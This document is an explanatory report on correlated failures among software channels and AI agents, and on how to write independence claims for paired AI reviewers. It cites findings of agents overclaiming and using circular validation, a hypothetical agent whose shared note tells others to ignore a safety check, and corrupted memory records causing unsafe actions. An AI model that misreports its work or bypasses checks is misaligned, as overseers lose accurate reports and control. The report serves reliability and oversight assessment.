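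Their model is still useful for showing a risk of running the same tests on both programs. Suppose two programs each have a pfd of 10⁻³ and have passed the same tests, which cover 90% of the demands the plant will produce. All their remaining failures must be in the other 10%, where each program fails on one demand in a hundred. Even if those failures are independent within that 10%, the programs fail together with probability 0.1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, ten times the product of their pfds. Chen and May suggest that using different tests for each program may help.

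### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods combine an assessor's beliefs before testing with the test results. They normally require the assessor to give a probability for every possible range of pfds, which few assessors can do. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements about these beliefs. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the calculation then uses the complete set of probabilities that gives the worst result among all those that fit the statements.

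Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed this approach for single channels. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a channel's pfd is below 10⁻³ and states no other belief about it. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the channel always fails, so the average pfd is about 0.1. Failure-free tests quickly reduce this figure, because a channel that always fails would not pass even one. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest using such results for the channel pfds in their own calculation, which otherwise treats those pfds as known.

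*Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) also made the idea of a perfect channel more practical by considering a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose pfd is practically zero. No realistic number of tests can distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in ten billion demands, and the difference hardly matters to a plant. Suppose A's pfd is 10⁻³ and there is a 99% chance that B's pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁷. The system's pfd is then at most about 10⁻³ × 10⁻² + 10⁻⁷, which is only 1% higher than the bound if B had a 99% chance of being perfect.

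Researchers have also looked for better evidence of perfection. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues model how this probability changes as a system runs without failing. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* covers evidence from the operation of similar earlier systems.

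How much a clean test record helps depends on how often an imperfect channel would fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a channel is imperfect. If an imperfect channel would have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, then 46,052 tests without a failure reduce that chance to about 0.1%. If it would have a pfd of 10⁻⁷, it would almost certainly pass all the tests, so the chance would stay at about 10%, although a channel that fails so rarely might well count as quasi-perfect.

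These calculations usually assume that the result of one test doesn't affect the chance of passing another. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) gives conservative limits without this assumption. Salako warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a very slight correlation between failures could lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

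A failure during testing can damage confidence even more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) examines how much failure-free operation an assessor must then see to regain it. For some initial beliefs, no amount is enough under the conservative method, whereas a standard Bayesian calculation with the same data gives a finite amount. One reason is that a single failure rules out the possibility that the software was fault-free.

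### What an assessor can check

The methods differ in how much of the calculation rests on evidence.

| Figure that the assessor needs | Evidence for it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pfd of a channel, down to about 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free tests | Whether the tests represent real demands |
| Probability that a simple channel is imperfect | Proofs, inspections, tests and records of similar systems | How to turn this evidence into a probability |
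| Probability of a shared problem, C | Common cause analysis | The number itself |
| Doubt that a pair is no worse than independent | How developers made the channels different | Almost all of the number |
| Effect of possible faults on each input | Results of inserting faults | Which faults to insert and how likely each is |

Better records could help with the doubt about independence. Littlewood and Povyakalo recommend recording every occasion when one channel fails and the other prevents a system failure, as well as every joint failure. They knew of no published data of this kind. Until such data exists, they suggest calculating how much doubt each previously accepted system could have tolerated, and using the smallest figure for a new system. This would make the new assessment at least as strict as earlier ones, but it would not show that the earlier ones were right.

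They think their method is most useful for challenging a claim. For example, an operator might claim a pfd of 10⁻⁶ for a pair of channels with individual pfds of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 failure-free tests. The calculation shows that the operator's initial doubt about the pair must have been no more than 2.4%. A regulator can then ask what justifies such high confidence.

ONR cites Littlewood and Povyakalo's method and the 2016 journal version of Chen and May's paper as key research on whether two complex computer-based systems can be shown to be independent, but it still calls the question open and has not adopted either method for justifying a pair of systems. The NRC gives no numerical credit for making common-cause failures less likely, so it has no obvious place for such a calculation.

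Sizewell B is the closest precedent, because its operator multiplied a pfd for a complicated computer system by one for a simple backup. However, the operator did not estimate the probability that the backup was perfect. With Littlewood and Rushby's suggested C of 10⁻⁵, their formula would not have supported the required 10⁻⁷, however good the two systems were.

An operator asking ONR to accept two diverse computer-based systems as a special case could still submit one of these calculations. ONR expects such a case to take account of relevant research, but also expects good design practice, compliance with nuclear standards and an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail.

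## How often AI agents fail together

AI agents fail often enough for researchers to count how often they fail together, which engineers can rarely do for the channels of a protection system because those fail so seldom. Since 2025 researchers have measured joint failures among hundreds of language models and, more recently, among agents that carry out long tasks. Most found far more joint failures than would occur if failures were independent. But they measured different things, and a figure that suits one arrangement of agents can be misleading for another.

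### What to measure

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same tasks. The most direct measure of how often they fail together is the chance that B fails on a task that A fails. Dividing that chance by B's overall failure rate gives a ratio, which is 1 if the failures are independent. If B fails on 10% of all tasks but on 40% of those that A fails, the ratio is 4.

Another measure is how often two agents give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, compared with chance. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two agents that choose among them at random will match a third of the time.

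For a backup agent B that takes over when agent A fails, the important measure is how often B fails on the same tasks as A, whether or not their wrong answers match. Matching answers matter more in a majority vote, because three agents with three different wrong answers don't form a majority. For a reviewer, the important measure is how often it approves A's mistakes. Checking is a different task from doing the work, so figures for two agents that both do the work are only a rough guide to how well one would review the other.

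*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) shows how the measures are related. Among questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, the share on which both give the same wrong answer equals the share that both get wrong, multiplied by the share of those on which their answers match.

Many researchers report a correlation between errors instead, written ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that turns it into a joint error rate. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

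P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models have the same error rate p, this simplifies to

P(B wrong | A wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.3, the second term soon dominates as the models improve.

| Error rate of each model | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong if ρ = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 |
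| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 300 |

In the last row, B is still wrong on about 30% of the tasks that A gets wrong. If the correlation stayed at 0.3, a backup could never cut failures by much more than a factor of three, however good both models became. Nobody knows whether it would, because researchers have mostly measured correlations on tasks that models often get wrong.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

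*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance.

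Random choice is a weak baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou set a stricter one by estimating chance agreement from the wrong answers that other models gave to the same question. The leaderboard figures also leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are more useful for assessing voting than backups.

Larger groups of models can fail together more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen attributes the difference to problems that every model fails, which cannot be identified from pairwise correlations.

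Multiple-choice tests may understate how often agents fail together when they have to write their own answers. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with the options removed, and there were 10 that every model got wrong. With the options restored, at least one model got each of those 10 right, though guessing probably helped in some cases.

Nine models can be worth little more than two when they vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

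k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges raises that number toward a limit of 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so a vote would have been unanimously wrong. Some of these mistakes may be debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

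### Whether better models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than less accurate ones, even after accounting for whether the models had the same developer. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer.

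*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Without that correction, accurate models look similar even if their mistakes are independent, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on about 82% of questions. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made the mistakes only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

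Later results are mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models' programs had less in common with other models' programs, apparently because strong models avoid simple mistakes that several weak ones make. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks between Claude and Gemini, the two best models it tested, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. These correlations measure how similarly the models strayed from task to task, not how often they failed together, but they are still a clear counterexample to a general rule that stronger models are more alike.

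The trend that Kim and Goel found therefore holds for multiple-choice questions and models up to early 2025, and may not hold for other work. Even where correlation rises, joint failures can become rarer. Two models with 30% error rates and a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on about 15% of tasks. If the error rates fall to 10% and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. The second model is then right on about 45% of the tasks the first gets wrong, down slightly from 49%.

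### How much a different developer helps

Errors are usually less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, but the difference is often small. The table includes figures from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data.

| Measurement | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
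| Chen, 15 models on a mixture of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models on one harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 judges | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, 15 models on true-or-false claims, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, the same models, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Gorbett and colleagues also checked whether the lower correlation meant fewer shared mistakes. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With the first kind of probe, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the second kind, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. The rate of shared mistakes depended as much on the models' own error rates as on the correlation, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual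 pairs. A developer can therefore gain much more by measuring particular pairs than by choosing models from two different companies.

Measuring how often two models fail together normally requires an answer key, which operators seldom have for live work. Gorbett and colleagues instead ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have made a shared mistake, whichever claim is true. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and this check could show without an answer key that at least 11% were. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as two correct answers.

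### Agents on longer tasks

Fewer researchers have measured joint failures among agents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports the largest experiment, with 6,000 missions for each combination of models. When both agents used the same model, agent A failed on 39.4% of missions and agent B on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. B therefore failed on 92% of the missions that A failed, about 2.5 times its overall failure rate.

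In that arrangement A handed its work to B, so some of B's failures may have come from poor input. But agents from different vendors working in parallel also failed together far more often than if their failures were independent. B's odds of failing were about 18.5 times as high when A failed as when A succeeded, and this odds ratio was the lowest in the experiment. At that ratio, if each agent failed on 38% of missions, B would fail on about 76% of the missions that A failed.

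Letting the same agent try again is a weak safeguard too. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. When a model got the first set wrong, it was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. Many of the errors therefore came from consistent misunderstanding.

Some weaknesses are so common that two agents are bound to show them on some of the same tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers eight models that each attempted 100 long research tasks. The agents overclaimed in 78% of the runs and relied on circular validation in 69%. If two agents each overclaim on 78% of tasks, both must overclaim on at least 56% of them, however different the agents are.

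### Repeating the N-version experiments with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 models attempted the task in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. The models ran in five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the original acceptance test and were then tested on a million random cases.

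Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. However, two or more failed on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if programs failed independently. Changing the language or the harness often made no difference. Among pairs where both programs had some failures, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs with different harnesses.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric test, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them can be enormous. The students had also shared mistakes in geometry, so the agents may have had trouble with the same parts of the problem. The agents may also have learned from similar examples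 of the code.

Ron and colleagues then tested a majority vote with every group of three programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. This is a threefold improvement, but one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173.

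The other two members of its group almost always outvoted that program, but voting did little about the common fault. The groups that still failed did so about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times. This would happen if two of the three members usually had the same mistake.

Nogueira and colleagues used a wider range of problems. They had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, using three styles of prompt. The prompts asked for the program directly, for step-by-step reasoning, or for an unconventional solution. Programs had to pass three basic tests to qualify. On a typical problem, about two-thirds of the pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and their failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed.

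A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 95%, so voting achieved 44% of that gain. With five programs from the same model, it achieved only 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all.

The best pair of models reached 97%, but one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 98% by itself. A developer who knows which model is best may therefore do better using it alone. The models in this study were not the strongest available, and contest problems are much smaller than most real software.

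Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Counting joint failures can miss this similarity if the tests expose the mistake at different times.

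### Causes that agents share

**Training data and distillation.** Different developers' models may learn from much of the same text, and some models learn from another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Tieman and Markou suspect that both help to explain why the 38 models they tested were so alike, but they didn't test either cause separately. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A match that close suggests a common origin, but it doesn't show whether that origin is shared training data, distillation or something else.

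After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further to follow instructions, a step called post-training. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to be more similar, and that this trend was stronger among models with post-training. This fits the idea that similar post-training makes models fail alike, though the researchers describe their analysis of causes as preliminary.

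**Prompts and specifications.** Prompt style had only a small effect in the coding study, which shows that rewording a request is a weak form of diversity. Sharing a prompt is still a risk, because a gap in it can mislead every agent, just as a gap in a specification can mislead every team that works from it.

**Tools.** *WideSWE* (2026) reports that moving one model from the Codex harness to Claude Code cut its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 42.5% to 32.5%. A harness can therefore cause its own failures, and agents on different models would share them if they all ran in that harness. But changing only the harness leaves the model's weaknesses in place. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), agents with related configurations, such as the same model in two harnesses, shared more kinds of failure.

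A model that grades another model's work will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues compared the scores that nine judge models gave to 39 models, and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Tests can have the same weakness. In one *WideSWE* case, an agent based two pieces of code and their tests on the same wrong assumption, so the tests passed.

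A bad grader can also distort the measurements. Chen's first grading program misread long answers and understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If a grader marks the same correct answer wrong for every model, the models appear to have failed together.

**Communication.** *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares agents that answer separately with agents that debate or pass answers along a chain. Communication often made the agents more likely to succeed or fail together. Agents that start with different answers can talk each other into the same mistake.

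### How one wrong lesson reaches every agent

Many agents keep notes on what they have learned and consult them in later tasks. Some systems pool these notes, so that every agent can use a lesson or skill that one agent records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes protocols that move such notes between models from different vendors. Agents with different developers, training and tools may then share the same notes.

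Suppose an agent's test fails because a server is briefly unavailable, and the agent wrongly concludes that a certain safety check always gives false alarms. It saves a note to ignore the check. Later, another agent encounters the same check, finds the note and follows it, though it might have handled the check correctly on its own. Both agents now fail on the same occasions because of the shared note, regardless of how similar their models are.

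A wrong lesson that affects two agents can raise their joint failure rate much more than it raises either agent's own rate. If each agent fails independently on 1% of tasks, both fail on one task in 10,000. If a wrong lesson then makes both fail on one further task in 1,000, the joint failure rate rises elevenfold, while each agent's own rate rises only to about 1.1%, a change that tests of single agents might not detect.

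Experiments show that a single record can do this kind of damage. *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record in each of 150 cases and kept everything else the same. Agents given the wrong record succeeded substantially less often and took unsafe actions. In *MemDoctor* (2026), distorted records raised an agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. An agent is therefore much better protected when it can check a lesson against its own evidence.

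Wrong lessons can also be hard to trace. When the model in the *MemDoctor* experiments looked for the cause of its failures without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases with distorted records. Deleting the original record may not be enough to remove the error. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to imitate stored examples, and they may then store their own faulty runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses the term "reproduction" for an old error shaping a new lesson in this way.

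Repetition can make a false note look well supported. If five agents read the note and each writes it back in different words, the shared memory contains six entries that appear to agree but come from one mistake. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested agents from four model families. Those that relied only on shared memory almost always repeated a false belief if nothing in the memory contradicted it, so a vote among such agents mostly counts how many of them have read it.

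Agents that keep separate notes don't pass their mistakes to one another. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours learning in a simulated world and wrote their own notes. One came to believe that it had to throw towers instead of placing them, and its score improved when researchers erased the belief. Other agents had different false beliefs or none. The researchers suggest letting agents share their discoveries to correct such errors. That could help if agents test what they read, but it could also spread one agent's false belief to all the others.

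### When mixed models do better

Mixed teams improve results in some experiments, particularly when their members are about equally good. Chen compared several answers from the best model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. With three answers each, the mixed group was right about 2.7 percentage points more often. When Chen combined models regardless of quality, a majority vote of three models did worse than the best of the three, by 2 points on the easier tests and 10 on the harder one, because weak models outvoted a strong one.

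Choosing models for their differences also helps. Tieman and Markou measured how well two models' answers to ordinary chat prompts compress together as computer files, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Answers with similar structure compress better together. They used this measure to select groups of five dissimilar models, then tested them on unrelated questions. Under majority vote, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy.

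Mixing models can also protect against complete failure. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), every team made of copies of one model scored zero on at least one of nine optimisation tasks, but a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a mixed team beat a team of the same size built from the best single model on a logic test. According to *When Agents Disagree* (2026), diversity helps only if the selector, which chooses the final answer, is good enough, and a poor selector makes a mixed team worse than a uniform one.

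The table compares the sizes of these gains, with the last row showing what a perfect selector could achieve.

| Comparison | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tieman and Markou: similar groups of five, then groups chosen for diversity | 12.7% | 11.4% | 1.1 times |
| Nogueira and colleagues: average program, then a vote of five | 12% | 9% | 1.3 times |
| Ron and colleagues: average program, then a vote of three | 387 per million | 131 per million | 3 times |
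| Chen: best of 67 models on mathematics, then a perfect choice among all 67 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 3.2 times |

The last row is an upper limit, because it assumes that the system always picks the right answer if any model gives it. Chen tried four ways of predicting which of 15 models to trust on each question in the easier tests, and none achieved more than about a tenth of the possible gain. A backup agent takes over only if the system detects that the first agent has failed, so it comes closer to the limit when failures can be detected reliably, for example because a program crashes or a proof doesn't check.

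## Writing an independence claim for diverse AI agents

In most experiments, adding more AI agents cut errors by a factor of about three or less. A company that relies on two agents therefore needs to know how often its own pair fails together. An independence claim should state how dependent the agents are, along with the evidence and its limits. Safety regulators and standards bodies already ask for most of what it should contain.

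| Part of the claim | Existing demand that it adapts |
|---|---|
| The function and the range of tasks | Nuclear: designers record the purpose of diversity and the hazard it guards against. IEC 61508: a rating covers one stated function |
| Evidence for each agent alone | Nuclear: diversity can't make up for weak evidence about a channel |
| An inventory of everything the agents share | Nuclear and IEC 61508: common cause analysis. Avionics: independence of functions and of development |
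| Measured joint failures, with a confidence bound | Nuclear: ONR's statistical tests and its 95 to 99% confidence |
| A cap on the credit | Nuclear: ONR's claim limits. IEC 61508: one extra level at most |
| Conditions that void the claim | Nuclear: evidence applies to the version that assessors examined, and operators review the case periodically |

### The function and the tasks

Suppose a company uses two AI agents to review proposed changes to its firewall rules, which control who can reach its computers. A change takes effect only if both agents approve it. The demand is an unsafe change, such as one that would expose a private database. The pair is a one-out-of-two system because either agent can block the unsafe change alone, so the pair fails only if both approve it. Two agents that write a report together aren't a one-out-of-two system, because a correct paragraph from one doesn't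 remove the other's mistake.

The company also has to define which changes the claim covers and how common each kind is. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". These frequencies matter because a learned model tends to do best on the situations most common in its training data, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that ONR commissioned from the British safety consultancy Adelard.

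The claim needs a separate figure for false alarms. If each agent wrongly blocks 1% of safe changes, the pair wrongly blocks between 1% and 2%. Engineers who lose too much time to false alarms may look for ways around the review.

### Evidence for each agent

The company should test each agent on this task, with the same model version, prompt and tools it will use in service. A vendor's benchmark score is a poor substitute. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software has a similar rule for operating experience. A nuclear operator can take credit for a system's record at another plant only if the functions and the range of inputs are demonstrably the same, and the record must identify the software version.

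Many models can also give a confidence score for an answer. Adelard warns against treating this score as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.

Like ONR, the task force doesn't let operators combine several weak systems into a claim of high reliability. A nuclear plant's operator therefore couldn't claim a very low combined miss rate for two agents that each miss 2% of unsafe changes, even if it could show that they fail independently.

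### What the agents share

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides what AI models can have in common into six categories, which are a good starting point for the inventory. The examples here apply them to the two firewall reviewers.

| Category | What the reviewers might share | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public examples that contain the same bad firewall rule | Ask the vendors how far their data overlaps |
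| Model lineage | A common base model, or a third model that both learned from | Compare their wrong answers |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same safety training | Measure joint failures for models from different vendors |
| Tools and context | A prompt, a document store or a scanner | Audit the configuration |
| Method of checking | Reliance on learned patterns | Find out which faults a fixed program or a proof could catch |
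| Standard for judging | A written security policy that is itself wrong | Have the policy's owner review it |

Choosing another vendor addresses shared training procedures, but it only partly addresses shared model lineage and does not address shared training data. Ghanem points out that IEEE 1012, a standard for independent verification, requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

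The company should also list any memory or evidence the reviewers share. If both reviewers consult the same list of private servers and it omits a server, both may approve a change that exposes that server.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting such weaknesses by finding the smallest number of upstream faults that could reach enough reviewers to get an action approved. In one of the paper's examples, two reviewers must both approve, and each gets its data through a separate interface. The count is two if analysts consider only faults in the interfaces, but falls to one if they notice that both interfaces query the same database.

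The count is therefore only as reliable as the list of faults behind it. Discovering another shared source can lower the count or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Adding reviewers doesn't raise it either, unless the company also requires more approvals. He and Yu tested their method with mathematical examples and simulations. It identifies which faults could spread, but not how often they do.

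### Measuring joint failures

Now suppose that testers give both reviewers 10,000 unsafe changes, in the proportions that the company expects. All the results here are invented.

| Result | Changes out of 10,000 | Reduction compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone wrongly approves | 200 | |
| Both would approve if they failed independently | 4 | 50 times |
| Both actually approve | 60 | 3.3 times |
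| Upper 95% bound on joint failures | about 74 | 2.7 times |

If the agents had failed independently, the second would have missed 2% of the changes that the first missed, or four out of 200. It actually missed 60, or 30%. The second agent is still useful, because it caught 140 of the first agent's 200 mistakes, but the pair failed 15 times as often as it would have if the agents' failures were independent.

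Another sample of 10,000 might have produced 50 joint failures or 70, so the company needs a margin. If the true average were about 74 per 10,000, testers would see 60 or fewer only 5% of the time. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the pair misses no more than 0.74% of unsafe changes. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.81% and the reduction is 2.5 times.

The calculation assumes that each test is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 60 failures came from six mistaken ideas, and the test set contained ten changes that triggered each one. The testers would then have seen only six separate events. The upper bound for six events is about 11.8, which corresponds to 118 joint failures and a reduction of only 1.7 times. Testers should look for common causes among the failures before they calculate a bound.

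A company should also choose the pair before the final test. If it tries 20 pairs and reports the best result, that result is probably partly luck. It can avoid this by using one set of tasks to choose the pair and another to measure it.

A different measure suits an agent that checks another agent's work. Ghanem divides the rate at which the checker misses the other agent's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. If those rates are 20% and 5%, the ratio is four. If the other agent makes a flaw in 2% of its tasks, the pair lets a flaw through in 0.4% of tasks, whereas someone who assumed independence would have calculated 0.1%.

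### Setting a cap

A company with good test results may claim too much. If the reviewers never failed together in 10,000 tests, the upper 95% bound on joint failures would be about three per 10,000, and the second agent would appear to cut failures by a factor of at least 67. A cap stops the company from claiming a reduction that large on test results alone.

A factor of ten is a reasonable starting point for the cap. It matches the rule of thumb for diverse software and roughly matches the one level that IEC allows. With this cap, the company could claim at best that the pair misses 0.2% of unsafe changes. The cap makes no difference in the worked example because the measured reduction is much smaller. Not every pair justifies the full tenfold credit, and a company that claimed it here without measuring would overstate the benefit by a factor of three.

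### When the claim stops applying

An update to either model should void the claim. Adelard explains that changing a model, its training data or its training process alters its behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, and the effects may seem unrelated to the change. Engineers therefore need to repeat far more tests than they would for ordinary software, where they can often show that a repair affects only one part of the program and repeat only the relevant tests.

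An update can improve one agent but make the pair worse. The new version of the first reviewer might miss 150 unsafe changes instead of 200, while the number that both reviewers miss could rise from 60 to 90. Tests of the first reviewer alone would show only the improvement.

A new prompt, tool or shared document should also void the claim, and so should a new lesson in a memory that both agents read. If such a lesson made both agents fail on an additional 1 in 200 unsafe changes, the pair's failure rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.1%, well above the bound.

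Nobody gets a warning when both agents approve an unsafe change, so the company may not notice a problem unless it looks for one. It can have engineers audit a sample of approved changes to estimate how many unsafe ones got through. If the true rate were 0.74%, the pair would miss 15 or more out of 1,000 unsafe changes less than 1% of the time, so that many misses would be good evidence that the claim no longer holds.

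If only one agent has changed, the company can still rely on the unchanged agent's individual result, since the pair can't miss more unsafe changes than either agent does alone. Here that miss rate would be 2%, or about 2.25% at the upper 95% bound.

### A bad claim and a better one

A bad claim for the two reviewers might read:

> The reviewers use models from different vendors, so they are independent. Each misses 2% of unsafe changes, so together they miss 0.04%.

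Both figures of 2% are correct, but the conclusion is wrong by a factor of 15. The company has also left out the range of changes, everything the agents share apart from the vendor, and the versions it tested. A better claim is longer and promises less:

> Two AI agents review changes to the company's firewall rules, and a change takes effect only if both approve it. This claim covers accidental errors of the kinds in last year's records, in similar proportions, but not deliberate attempts to mislead the agents. In tests on 10,000 unsafe changes, each agent wrongly approved 200 and both wrongly approved 60. Testers looked for common causes and found no large groups of related failures. With 95% confidence, the pair wrongly approves at most 0.74% of such changes, compared with 2% for one agent in the tests. The second agent therefore cuts failures by a factor of about 2.7. The company would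 not have claimed more than a factor of ten, whatever the result. The agents use models from different vendors but share a security policy, a list of private servers and probably much of their training data. Engineers compare the server list with the network every week. The company cannot inspect the training data and relies on the joint tests to reveal its effects. The claim ends if either model changes, if the company changes a prompt, a tool or the policy, or if a new lesson enters a memory that both agents read. It also ends if the mix of firewall changes shifts, if audits find 15 or more joint failures per 1,000 unsafe changes, or after six months. If it ends because only one agent has changed, the company will claim only the unchanged agent's own failure rate until it has repeated the tests. If it ends for any other reason, an engineer must approve every firewall change.

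An outside assessor could check most of this by repeating the tests, comparing model versions or asking to see the weekly checks of the server list. With the bad claim, the assessor would have only the names of two vendors to check.

### What the tests can't cover

The test results apply only to changes like those in the test set. Suppose 5% of the unsafe changes involve an unusual type of network, and these cause 40 of the 60 joint failures. If the company expands and this type grows to 20% of unsafe changes, the pair's failure rate will roughly triple, from 0.6% to about 1.8%, although neither agent has changed.

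Graders can also miss failures. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR, warns that some AI outputs are "plausible but wrong" and may go unnoticed for some time. If the graders overlooked 20 changes that both agents wrongly approved, the real number of joint failures was 80, above the bound of 74.

A test of ordinary size can't show much about rare disasters. If both agents would approve a catastrophic change once in 100,000 unsafe changes, a test of 10,000 unsafe changes has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the test finds no such approvals, the company can claim only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. For failures this serious, the company needs another safeguard, such as a simple program that rejects any change exposing certain servers.

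Attacks are a different problem because an attacker looks for inputs on which both agents fail, however rare those inputs are in ordinary work. Ghanem cites evidence that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure. The company therefore has to treat attacks separately, for instance by limiting who can propose a change and what one change can do.

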